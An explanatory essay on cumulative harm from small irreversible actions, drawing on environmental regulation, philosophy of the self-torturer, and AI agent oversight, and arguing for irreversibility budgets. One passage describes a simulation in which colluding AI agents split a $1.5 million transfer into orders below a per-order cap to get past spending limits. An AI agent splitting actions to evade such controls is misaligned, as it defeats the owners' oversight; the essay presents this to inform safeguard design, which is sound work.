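# Cumulative harm from small irreversible actions, and irreversibility budgets

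## Thresholds, irreversible harm and how approval works

Cumulative harm is the damage that many separate actions do together. Reviewers who approve actions one at a time can miss it, because if they consider only the harm of each action, they will approve any number of small ones. The total may stay low if the harm heals or someone can repair it, but it only rises if nobody can undo the harm. Environmental regulators have worked on this problem since the 1970s. In 2026 researchers proposed an irreversibility budget for AI agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) describes it as a running total of irreversible harm that a trusted program updates before each action, blocking any action that would push the total over the limit.

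Norway is a clear case. The public broadcaster NRK and Zander Venter, a scientist at the Norwegian Institute for Nature Research (NINA), used machine learning to search more than 40,000 satellite images for natural land that people had built on between 2017 and 2022. NRK's *Norway in Red, White, and Grey* reported in January 2024 that they had found 44,000 sites. The loss came to 79 square metres a minute, and NINA's *Documenting nature loss with eyes from the sky and AI* gives the five-year total as 207 square kilometres. These figures are minimums because the method missed forest roads, wind farms and logging. The average site was about 4,700 square metres, smaller than a football pitch, and a few motorways and railway lines raise that average.

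Each municipality in Norway decides whether to allow building within its borders, and no national limit constrains those decisions. On the mountain of Blefjell, developers built holiday cabins a few at a time. Each small development drew little attention, and nobody had added up the cabins, car parks and gravel roads. By NRK's count, together these made up the largest disruption of wetland in the country in recent years.

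The mayor at the time defended the approval of the cabins, crediting them with 150 to 200 full-time jobs and disputing the maps that marked the land as wetland. Elsewhere, a university hospital replaced a frog pond. The 44,000 sites together cover less than a thousandth of Norway, but builders were opening more than ten sites a day in the country's scarcest habitats, such as wetlands and wild reindeer areas. The environment minister conceded that the authorities had no overview and promised an accounting system for natural land. Such a system may not be enough, since according to Norwegian SciTech News' *No, we don’t need more and more data about nature* (2025), municipalities were gathering ever more data on nature without always knowing what to do with it.

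In 1966 the economist Alfred E. Kahn called this pattern the tyranny of small decisions. His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which closed in May 1959. Travellers took the car, the bus or the plane whenever that was more convenient, and were then dismayed to lose the only service that ran in all weathers. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reprints the core of Kahn's argument. If a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market responds with a large change X equal to a hundred x's, it does not follow that they would have voted for X.

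The environmental scientist William Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied the idea to damage that nobody had planned. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through hundreds of small conversions. Drainage canals, roads and wells, added one at a time, damaged the Florida Everglades. Odum thought the public, if asked, would probably have chosen to keep the marshes, which is plausible but a guess. Ithaca travellers didn't need an official's approval to take the bus, whereas someone approved every cabin at Blefjell. When someone has to approve each action, the outcome depends on what that person has to look at.

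### Why approvers use thresholds

A per-action threshold, or materiality threshold, is a level of harm below which a single action passes without further review. Approvers use thresholds because they cannot study every action. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, which licenses construction and filling in American waters and wetlands, has issued "nationwide permits" for minor activities since 1977. Its *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) contains the current 57 permits, which cover activities from mooring buoys to housing developments. Under some of these permits, a builder who keeps to the conditions can start work without telling the Corps. Under others, the builder sends a notice first and in most cases may begin if the Corps does not reply within 45 days. In the 2024 fiscal year, the Corps took an average of 55 days to process a notice and 253 days to process a standard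 individual permit.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers argues that this gap itself protects wetlands, because developers shrink their projects to qualify for the faster route. That is a fair point, but the gap also gives developers a reason to present one large project as several small ones. To limit cumulative harm, the statute requires that activities under a general permit have only minimal effects, both separately and cumulatively. Many people who commented on the 2026 permits objected that the Corps had never meaningfully analyzed the permits' effects. The Corps replied that it examines the combined effects nationally, then regionally, and again when it verifies a particular project. That last check usually does not happen for projects that developers don't have to report.

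Approvers have to allow some irreversible harm, because vetoing every action that can't be undone would stop most work. Building a hospital destroys the ground it stands on, and a firm would have to close if it couldn't send emails, settle bills or publish prices, which are also irreversible. Approvers therefore need thresholds to decide how much irreversible harm deserves a closer look.

Environmental impact assessment is a formal way of answering that question by studying a project's environmental consequences before anyone approves it. It begins with screening, in which an authority decides whether a project needs an assessment and how thorough it should be. The legal test is significance, meaning whether the likely effects are large enough to require a full assessment. In the United States, under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, an agency can exempt whole categories of routine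 action. If it is unsure about a project, it writes a short "environmental assessment". If that shows significant effects are likely, the agency prepares a full "environmental impact statement", with more rigorous analysis and more public involvement. Otherwise, the project can go ahead on the basis of the short document. The act requires agencies to study and weigh environmental damage, but does not forbid them to approve projects that cause it.

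Most projects get only a short assessment. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis*, a handbook from the 1990s by the White House body that oversees the act, puts a typical year's output at 45,000 short assessments and 450 full statements. The Council warned that the short ones tend to underestimate cumulative effects, meaning the combined effects of a project and everything else that affects the same place, because they focus on whether effects are significant. It cited a check of 89 short assessments from the first half of 1992. Only 35 mentioned cumulative effects, and nearly half of those gave no evidence for their conclusions. The sample is small and old, but the result is consistent with the agencies' incentives, since an agency writing a short assessment to show that a project is minor has little reason to look for other projects around it.

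### Agents, tool calls and plans

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A tool call is one such action, which reads or changes something outside the agent. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) describes the usual cycle, in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result and plans again, sometimes for hours.

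An agent's mistake in this cycle persists outside the conversation. When a chatbot gives bad advice, by contrast, the user can notice the error and ignore it before anything outside the conversation has changed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action can limit which corrections remain possible later, so its harm includes whatever follows from it.

A person can approve each of an agent's tool calls before it runs, or a program can do so by rule. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes one such program, POLAR, which works out how a call might be reversed and rejects the call if its reversibility falls below a threshold. Alternatively, the agent can write a plan, which someone accepts or amends before the first step runs. This lets the reviewer see the steps of a task together, which approving calls one at a time does not. But an agent that replans after each observation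 may take steps that were not in the plan the reviewer saw.

People who supervise AI agents have limited attention, as permit officers do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default for approval of each action. New users switch to full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Across Anthropic's wider traffic, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, partly because approving every step is less practical when there are more steps. Experienced users also interrupt Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, and argues that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This is a good argument for coding, where users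 can usually restore earlier versions of their files. It is weaker for irreversible actions such as sending an email, because interrupting the agent afterward does not undo them.

### Degrees of irreversibility

How much an approver should worry about an action depends on what it would take to undo it. Zhai and colleagues sort agent actions into four classes. They study users who change their minds halfway through a task, so they ask what it would take to make the state of the world match the new request.

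| Class | Definition | Examples | Cost of undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect ("idempotent") | The action leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file; querying a database | None |
| Exactly undoable ("reversible") | A second action restores the earlier state exactly | Creating a file, then deleting it | The cost of the second action, usually small |
| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Sending an email, then a correction; booking a ticket, then cancelling for a fee | Always above zero |
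| Irreversible | No compensation exists, or its cost is prohibitive | A settled payment; deleting the only copy of some data | No price buys full satisfaction of the new request |

In the paper's notation, an action *a* is exactly undoable if there is an action *a*⁻¹ such that exec(*a*⁻¹) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ id, meaning that carrying out *a* and then *a*⁻¹ has the same effect as doing nothing. The label "idempotent" for the first class is less apt, because in computing it normally describes an action that has the same result whether it is performed once or twice. Deleting a file meets that description, yet it changes the world. The added condition that the outside world stays unchanged is what matters for the first class.

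Zhai and colleagues show that the costs in the last two classes do not depend on the agent's skill. Once an email has arrived, a better planner cannot unsend it. Only changing the tools or the workflow helps, for example by adding a cancellation function or leaving the irreversible steps until last.

The boundaries between the classes are less sharp than the table suggests. People may disagree about what is "acceptable" or "prohibitive", and the same delete command can cause a permanent loss or only a nuisance, depending on whether a backup exists. Compensation also rarely restores everything. The cancellation fee is gone, and some recipients will have acted on the first email before the correction came. The residual loss is what remains after every available repair, refund or recovery. It is a more useful measure than a yes-or-no label because it can range from zero to the whole of the harm.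 For practical purposes, an action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effect, or if undoing it would involve a cost or delay that nobody would accept.

A delay in repairing harm can matter more than the price of the repair. Oil and gas companies in Louisiana dug canals through coastal marshes to reach their wells and piled the mud into banks alongside. In *Reversing wetland death from 35,000 cuts*, Turner and McClenachan (2018) counted 35,163 well permits on land, with about 1.6 hectares of canal for each permit. They estimate that the canals altered the flow of water and so indirectly destroyed 4.6 times as much land as they occupied, based on a correlation between canals and land loss across map squares. Dragging the banks back into the canals restores marsh and costs about $12,000 a hectare, or $335 million for all the abandoned canals. However, full recovery takes more than twenty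 years, and only 33 canals and a few others had been treated this way. The damage counts as compensable if judged by price, but it was close to permanent for anyone who depended on the marsh in the meantime.

Someone also has to assign the classes. *Can You Undo It?* proposes a shared format for different kinds of tool to declare how reversible their calls are. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to tools, already lets a tool carry hints such as "read-only" or "destructive", with a warning not to trust hints from untrusted sources. Even accurate labels don't show how often an agent uses a tool. Zhai and colleagues score a task by the share of its available tools that have no effect or one that can be undone exactly. A task with nineteen harmless tools and one irreversible one scores 0.95, however often the agent calls the irreversible one.

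### How common irreversible actions are

In a February 2026 study, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' use of its models and found that 0.8% of them, about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Four-fifths of all the sampled calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.

The 0.8% figure is rough. Claude, Anthropic's own model, made the classifications, and for privacy reasons the researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand. They also could not always tell real actions from simulated ones in tests. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues class as compensable. A stricter definition would therefore reduce the 8,000, and a broader one that included every cancellation fee could increase it. Nearly half of the calls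 came from software engineering, and sampling by call gives extra weight to long jobs with many repeated file edits. The share of irreversible calls could well be higher in sales or finance, and the share of tasks with at least one such call is very likely higher than 0.8%.

The study also doesn't show how calls combined over time, because Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests into sessions and so examined each call in isolation. The 8,000 might be scattered across thousands of unrelated jobs, or they might include long runs in which a few agents repeatedly wrote to the same customers.

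## How small harms add up below a per-action threshold

Whether 8,000 irreversible tool calls matter depends on how their harms combine. In the simplest case the harms add, so *n* actions that each cause harm *h* cause a total of *nh*. A rule that allows every action with *h* below a threshold *t* limits the harm from each action but not the number of actions, so it doesn't limit the total. Suppose a company lets its software agents cause losses of up to $500 without review, and each action costs it $400. A hundred actions would cost $40,000 and ten thousand would cost $4 million, all without review. The harm from Norway's 44,000 building sites added up in the same way.

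*The Two Genie Game* (2026) derives a similar formula for a user who accepts a series of actions because each one improves the only score the user can see. The hidden harm of each step is limited, but the limit on the total harm grows in proportion to the number of steps. The score can therefore rise with every step while the community's welfare falls.

### Harm that heals and harm that does not

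Simple addition assumes that the old harm is still there when the new harm arrives. To allow for recovery, let *S* be the harm present now and *r* the share of it that disappears before the next action:

S(next) = (1 − r)S + h

*Regulation Over Time*, a set of lecture notes on environmental economics, uses this equation for pollutants that build up, with β for the share that persists, 1 − *r*. The stock stops growing when the amount that heals, *rS*, equals the amount that arrives, *h*, which happens at *S* = *h*/*r*. If *r* is zero, the stock never levels off and is equal to *nh*. The table assumes a clean starting state and *h* = 1.

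| Recovery between actions | After 10 actions | After 100 | After 1,000 | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.6 | 63 | 100 | 100 |
| None | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No limit |

After ten actions, harm that heals slowly looks almost the same as harm that never heals, so a short trial cannot tell them apart.

Chemical pollution is a real example. In *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?*, Cousins, Ng and colleagues (2019) modelled the steady release into air, sea and soil of chemicals with half-lives of 2 days and 2,000 days. In the one-stock equation above, a chemical released continuously levels off at an amount proportional to its half-life. That amount is about three days' worth of emissions for a 2-day half-life and about eight years' worth for a 2,000-day half-life. The longer-lived chemical takes some 18 years to reach nine-tenths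 of its final level.

A chemical's persistence matters most when someone discovers an unexpected effect. A ban quickly ends exposure to a short-lived chemical but leaves the existing stock of a persistent one in place. In 1973 the chemist James Lovelock concluded that the presence of chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigeration, "constitutes no conceivable hazard". Nobody yet knew that they destroy stratospheric ozone. Governments later agreed to phase them out by 2000, but scientists still expect the ozone layer to take decades to recover.

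Regulators also revise what they consider safe. *Is Persistence a Hazard?* (Scheringer and Cousins, 2026) compares two drinking-water limits for PFOA, a persistent industrial chemical. West Virginia's 2002 guideline was 150 micrograms per litre, and the 2025 national limit is 4 nanograms per litre, which is 37,500 times lower. Comparing a state guideline with a federal rule may exaggerate how far any one regulator changed its mind. But even after a regulator tightens a limit, the PFOA that companies released under the old one remains in the water.

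### When small harms cancel out

One defence of thresholds is that reviewers can ignore small harms because they mostly cancel out or heal. This is true of many actions. The noise from a building site stops when the machines do, and a shop's occasional errors in giving change partly offset each other.

Small gains and losses tend to cancel out when they affect the same thing and are equally likely. If each of 10,000 actions adds or removes $1 at random, the net change is typically about $100, because it grows only with the square root of the number of actions. But with even a slight bias, such as 51% of the actions losing $1 and 49% gaining it, the expected loss is $200 and grows in direct proportion to the number of actions. One-way effects are the extreme case because every action pushes in the same direction, as when builders fill in marshes and hardly ever dig them out again.

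The healing defence requires a recovery rate above zero, a tolerable eventual level, *h*/*r*, and recovery that keeps working as the stock grows. The eventual level doubles if people act twice as often. *Sustainable development with stock pollution* (Hediger, 2009) treats the complete destruction of nature's capacity to absorb pollution as a separate case. In the equation, *r* then drops to zero, and a stock that had been stable for years begins to grow without limit. For an irreversible action, *r* is zero from the start, so the defence never applies.

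### Tipping points

Harm can also stay negligible until the total crosses a level that nobody knows in advance. A lake might absorb 999 loads of fertiliser without visible change and lose its fish at the 1,000th. A reviewer who judges each load by the change it makes will find 999 harmless loads and one that killed the fish. If farmers had added 1,200 loads before anyone investigated, removing any single load would not have saved the fish, so the reviewer would conclude that no load caused the loss.

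A more careful reviewer would include in each load's expected harm the chance that it is the one that tips the lake. Suppose the loss would be $10 million and the tipping point is equally likely to be any load from the first to the 10,000th. The expected harm of the first load is then $1,000, which could still be below the per-action threshold. After 9,000 uneventful loads, only 1,000 possibilities remain, so the expected harm of the next load is $10,000. The risk per load has risen tenfold, even though the long safe record might reassure a reviewer. This calculation assumes that a tipping point exists. If there may be none, a safe record is also evidence of that, and the risk rises more slowly or even falls.

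Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, warns that minor tool calls by military AI agents, each authorised, can together cross a point of no return. The paper offers no measured case. *Institutional Harm through Threshold Cascades* (2026) models one way this could happen among people. In the model, each member of an institution begins to harm others when the pressure on them exceeds a personal threshold. Rules and hierarchy alone never push anyone past that threshold, but an outside shock combined with the influence of colleagues can. Each person who crosses it adds to the pressure on the rest. The model assumes that nobody who starts harming others ever stops, so removing the shock does not restore the earlier state.

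### Small chances of a large loss

Some actions do no harm on most occasions and cause a disaster on rare ones. If each of *n* independent actions has a chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000, a hundred actions carry a risk of about 1%, and 10,000 actions carry a risk of 63%. A reviewer could reasonably pass any one of them. (When one cause can make many actions fail together, this formula no longer holds.)

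*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests how harm accumulates in an actual AI task. In the study, 19 language models edited real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model made a change and then reversed it, ten times over, so a perfect model would have returned the original document. Even the three best models lost an average of about 25% of the content over these 20 edits.

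Large failures, rather than an accumulation of small errors, caused between 81% and 97% of the damage, depending on the model. Models often got through a round trip almost perfectly and then lost 10 or more points out of 100 in a single one. Better models had these large failures later and less often, but did not make fewer small errors. The damage in this task is therefore better described as a repeated risk of large failure than as a sum of small errors.

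The best model had a large failure in 6.5% of runs by the end of the first round trip and in 38.1% by the end of the tenth. Independent failures at a constant rate would have produced 49%. The observed rate may be lower because some documents were easier, and runs on those were more likely to survive the early edits. The study dates from April 2026 and newer models have overtaken the ones it tested, so the rates are probably out of date. But the rise from 6.5% to 38.1% shows that a short test can greatly understate the risk of failure in a long job.

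### Risk over an endless run

If the risk per action is fixed, disaster becomes certain in the long run, however small the risk. If the risk shrinks over time, there is a chance of never having a disaster only if it shrinks fast enough that the risks of all the actions add up to a finite number (and no single action is certain to cause one). The three sequences below all begin at 1 in 10,000.

| Risk of each successive action | Total risk after 10,000 actions | After 100,000 | Endless run |
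|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Certain |
| 1 in 10,000, 1 in 10,001, 1 in 10,002 … | 50% | 91% | Certain |
| 1 in 100², 1 in 101², 1 in 102² … | 1% | 1% | 1% |

In the middle row, disaster is still certain even though the average risk per action falls toward zero. Steady improvement in safety is therefore not enough if it is too slow.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves a result of this kind about reinforcement learners, agents that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. Such an agent is "asymptotically optimal" if, in any computable environment, it eventually performs as well as possible from its current position. The paper shows that an asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, be destroyed or incapacitated.

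The proof first shows that the agent must try every sequence of actions infinitely often to keep its guarantee of optimality. Suppose it tries some sequence only finitely many times. There is a possible environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal there. Now suppose that one sequence destroys the agent with probability at least ε whenever the agent tries it in certain recurring circumstances. After *n* such tries, the chance of survival is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as *n* grows.

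The agent avoids destruction only if destruction becomes impossible at some point. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer destroy itself. The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment secures near-maximum reward forever, which they call the No Heaven assumption. If one did, the agent could find it and stop exploring.

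The theorem does not show how soon the end comes, and its guarantee of optimal performance in every computable world is extremely demanding and one that few designers need. An agent without the guarantee can stop experimenting. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that earns half a point per step from a safe action and might, from some unknown date, earn a full point from a second action. One early try is worthwhile. But if the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever earn the full point is below 1%, and another try is worth less than staying with the safe action. An agent that stops then has taken only a finite number of risks.

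An agent can also let someone else explore for it. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent, Mentee, that hands control to a mentor when it expects to learn enough from watching. In the long run, Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less often, but this approach is only as safe as the mentor.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, examine how much help such an agent needs. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, each conditional on no catastrophe so far, so they do not need to assume that the steps are independent. They find that, in general, an agent either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn from examples, and an action that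 is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones, the agent can ask less and less often while its total risk approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on this with an agent that acts alone in familiar situations and asks in unfamiliar ones. It too requires the total chance of catastrophe to go to zero, because requiring only a falling average would allow the case in the middle row of the table.

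### Many actors and deliberate splitting

The same arithmetic applies when different people take the actions, except that nobody sees the total. Suppose a river can take 1,000 kilograms of a metal that never breaks down, and the law allows each factory to release 10 kilograms over its lifetime. The river is safe with 50 factories, but with 200 it receives twice what it can take, and an inspector who visits every factory will find that each has obeyed the law. The 101st factory takes the river over its limit by releasing the same amount as the first. In simulations in *The Irreversibility Budget*, limits on individual purchasing agents likewise kept ten agents within the owner's total limit, but not fifty.

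An actor who knows the threshold can also exploit it by dividing an action with harm *H* into more than *H*/*t* pieces, each small enough to pass. *The Irreversibility Budget* simulates an attack of this kind, in which colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below a $50,000 cap. The whole sum went through, even though each agent also had a limit on how often it could order. The simulation shows that order caps and rate limits can fail to stop splitting, but not how often anyone tries it.

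A reviewer who sees one order at a time cannot distinguish a piece of a split transfer from an ordinary small purchase, but the two respond differently to a change in the rule. If the company cuts its cap to $5,000, ordinary buyers may keep placing the same orders, with more of them going to review, while the attacker will divide the transfer into 300 pieces instead of 30. A program can produce the extra orders almost as easily, whereas a property developer who filed ten times as many applications would need ten times as many drawings and fees, which might make splitting pointless.

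### Lowering the threshold

There is a reasonable case for lowering the threshold. Reviewers see more actions and can refuse those that do little good, and splitting an action into smaller ones takes more money or time wherever each application does. If the harm heals, the benefit is also permanent, because preventing half the harm halves its eventual level of *h*/*r*. The extra work is not always prohibitive. At a minute each, a person could review the 8,000 apparently irreversible tool calls in Anthropic's sample in roughly 133 hours, if there were a reliable way to pick them out.

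When harm is permanent, preventing half of it only doubles the time until the total reaches any given level. Suppose the company with the $400 actions lowers its threshold from $500 to $300, so that all 10,000 actions a year go to review. If reviewers reject a tenth of them, the annual loss falls from $4 million to $3.6 million, and losses reach $20 million after about five and a half years instead of five. If reviewers judge that each action is worth its $400, they reject none and the total grows as before. If the agents divide their work into $200 actions, none go to review, and twice as many actions cause the same $4 million annual loss.

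Small risks accumulate in the same way. Cutting the chance of disaster per action from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 reduces the risk over 10,000 actions from 63% to 39%, but after 20,000 actions it is back at 63%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that neither review nor reversal can replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. In its model, expected harm is the probability of a harmful action multiplied by its severity and by how widely its effects spread. Review catches some harmful actions and reversal repairs some of the damage, while prevention means removing the agent's ability to cause the harm at all.

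Even if the threshold is zero and a person reviews every action, harm still accumulates from the actions they approve. To stop this, reviewers would have to refuse some actions that look acceptable on their own, which they could justify only if they knew how much harm earlier approvals had already allowed.

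## Why approving each step on its merits can end badly

A reviewer who refuses an action that looks acceptable on its own has to explain why. Philosophers have looked for such an explanation since Warren Quinn published *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), in which one person makes every decision knowing what it leads to, yet ends up in a state they would give up everything to escape.

### The self-torturer

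The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a case in which a person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000 (excruciating). Once a week the wearer can try all the settings, but must then return to the current one and decide whether to move up by one. Each move pays $10,000 and is permanent. The wearer cannot feel any difference between neighbouring settings, although settings far apart feel very different.

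Every week the wearer has the same reason to turn the dial up: they get $10,000 for a change too small to feel. A wearer who does this for 1,000 weeks, or about nineteen years, will have $10 million and be in constant agony. They would then gladly return all the money to get back to setting 0, but the dial does not turn down.

The wearer prefers each setting, with its extra payment, to the one before it, but also prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million. These preferences form a loop. The standard theory of rational choice rules out such loops because it requires preferences to be transitive, meaning that someone who prefers C to B and B to A must also prefer C to A. Yet the wearer seems to be an ordinary person who likes money and dislikes pain.

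The dial only goes up, so the wearer has to live with the pain for the rest of their life. If they could buy back setting 0 for $10 million, the mistake would mean only some years of discomfort and pain.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a variant in which the wearer forgets each offer, blames the pain on an accidental injury and expects no further offers. Accepting each offer then seems reasonable, even though accepting them all still ends in agony. A reviewer who sees one application at a time, with no record of earlier approvals, is in much the same position.

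### Whether every step is worth taking

Several philosophers deny that it is. In *Self torture and group beneficence* (1997), Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy imagine that the wearer first tries the settings many times in different orders, describing each with a phrase such as "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Since the lowest and highest settings get different descriptions, some neighbouring settings must differ in how often they get each one. The wearer might call one setting moderately painful 3.7% of the time and the next one 4%. That is evidence that the next setting hurts slightly more, even if the wearer can't feel the difference on any one occasion. Each extra $10,000 also matters less to someone who is already rich, so at some point another step is no longer worth it. *The Self-Torturer*, a chapter of *Paradox Lost*, likewise concludes that an undetectable harm can outweigh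 a detectable benefit.

Voorhoeve and Binmore, in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, also defend transitivity. They argue that if no step made the pain perceptibly worse, the steps could not add up to agony, so that version of the story is contradictory. In the version where each step hurts a little, they think people go wrong by ignoring the added pain because the two pain levels are so similar, and deciding on the money alone. People who see the result of this habit will revise their preferences.

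In an invented example from Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, the value of the money rises by the same amount with each setting, while the badness of the pain grows by about a third. The wearer does best to stop at setting 10, and by setting 16 is worse off than at the start. Budolfson (2024), in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*, points out that economists use the same reasoning to find the best level of pollution.

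Approving each step on its merits works only if reviewers know the running total. Suppose each permit to discharge waste into a lake brings $100,000 in benefits. The first permit causes $1,000 of damage, the second $2,000, the third $3,000 and so on, because each load enters a dirtier lake. The best number of permits is about 100, for a net gain of $4.95 million, and by the 200th permit the total damage exceeds the total benefit. A reviewer who knows how many permits came before can stop at about 100, but one who assesses each permit as if the lake were clean will estimate $1,000 of damage every time and keep approving them.

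Tenenbaum and Raffman object that some cases have no best stopping point. Suppose each cigarette gives a smoker the same pleasure and carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. The trade-off never changes, so under the standard theory a smoker with stable preferences may always smoke or never smoke, but may not smoke a few cigarettes and then quit. They find this implausible, since quitting after a few seems sensible.

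A defender of the standard theory can reply that the smoker has rounded a small risk down to zero, and that if each cigarette is worth its risk, so are all of them together. But many people would accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of disaster for a modest benefit and refuse a 63% risk for 10,000 such benefits. A reviewer who shares that attitude cannot act on it when judging one action at a time.

### When the fault lies in the series

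Tenenbaum and Raffman accept that each step, taken alone, is worth taking. Their example is Barry, who has chronic back pain. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows there won't be another. He may accept, and arguably should, even if his pain is already at the level where a sensible self-torturer would have stopped. If so, the mistake is taking the whole series of steps, rather than any particular one.

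They explain this by the vagueness of most human aims, which no single act completes or ruins. An author can read one more newspaper article and still finish writing a book, but not if she always reads one more. Such an aim requires enough work over time, but not at any particular moment. It also makes it permissible for her to work now even when reading looks better. Similarly, someone who wants a life relatively free of pain must stop the dial at a tolerable setting, but may choose any of many settings.

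Elson replies that this is a version of the heap puzzle. Removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing enough grains does. The rule that one grain never matters must therefore fail somewhere, even if nobody can know where or the boundary is indeterminate. Elson thinks the rule that one more turn of the dial is always worth it fails in the same way, though he concedes that truly imperceptible increases are a problem for every view. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) adds that the wish to avoid pain comes in degrees and is not vague.

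I find neither side's account complete, but they agree that the wearer should stop somewhere in a middle range.

### Choosing a stopping point and keeping to it

Quinn advised choosing an acceptable stopping point and keeping to it. But a wearer who reaches a planned stop at setting 25 could go to 26, feel no different and be $10,000 richer. Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is irrational about going to 26 if it is also acceptable.

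The philosopher Michael Bratman answers that a wearer who abandons the plan at 25 will have little reason to keep to a later plan, and so should expect to continue to the end and regret it. Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that a rational person can stop at 26 or 30 without a plan, just as people stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo. They may be right about such a person, but an institution is less likely to stop in time, because its officials change, its applicants keep asking, and the case for 26 applies equally to 27.

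White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, judges the wearer's choices by the plan that would have been reasonable at the start, even if the wearer never adopted one. A reviewer who takes over a series of approvals with no set limit can therefore ask what limit a sensible predecessor would have set.

Budolfson doubts that anyone could choose well at the outset, because trying a setting for a few minutes does not show what it is like to live with that pain, or that much money, for years. He advises continuing until you can tell you have passed the best point, and then stopping. He compares this to a game in which someone secretly draws a number between 1 and 1,000. Each day you stay in, you win $10,000 if the secret number is higher than the day's number, and otherwise you lose $100.

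This advice is sensible for the game, where going a day too far costs $100, but it is much worse when the harm is permanent and slow to appear. By the time anyone could tell that chlorofluorocarbon use had passed the best point, the damage was set to last for decades.

### Environmental damage and many hands

In 2006 the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argued in *Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that environmental destruction can happen without the conflicts of interest people usually blame for it, in which some gain and others are harmed. Her example is a united community that values its health but also enjoys luxuries whose production or use spreads carcinogens. Another month of luxury brings large rewards and no significant change in anyone's health, but years of it will make people ill. The argument does not show how much real damage arises this way, but it does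 mean that a municipality like the one at Blefjell could lose its wetlands even if all its residents wanted the same things.

When many people contribute, each can also say that their part made no difference. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) cites the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who imagines driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. The drive gives some pleasure and, in normal circumstances, causes no meaningful harm through the atmosphere.

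Parfit's *Reasons and persons* (1984) gives a starker example. A thousand torturers each give their own victim a thousand tiny shocks, which together are agonising. They then change the wiring so that each torturer gives one imperceptible shock to each of the thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but now no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no perceptible difference by itself.

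Kagan (2011) tries to explain the wrong without appealing to sets of acts. He argues that if a victim reports no pain before anyone presses a button and agony after a thousand presses, the report must change at some press. That press makes a difference, and any torturer's press could be the one, so each carries some expected harm, as each load of fertiliser does in a lake with an unknown tipping point. Julia Nefsky objects that pain can worsen without any sharp boundary, so there may be no single press that makes the difference.

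Their dispute matters for deciding what each torturer did wrong, but a reviewer who approves all thousand presses does not need to settle it, because together those approvals raise the pain from nothing to agony.

### Fixing the limit in advance

The wearer can avoid this outcome by choosing a maximum setting before turning the dial. Tenenbaum and Raffman observe that someone choosing once among all the settings would never choose the last one. If the maximum is 25, the wearer only has to check each week whether the dial is below 25. An irreversibility budget applies the same check to the running total of harm.

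A limit near the best point works whichever philosopher is right. If some steps are not worth taking, the limit blocks most of them. If every step is worth taking alone but the series as a whole is a mistake, the limit ends the series while the result is still tolerable. However, it will sometimes block an action like Barry's injection, which would have been worthwhile because nothing similar was going to follow.

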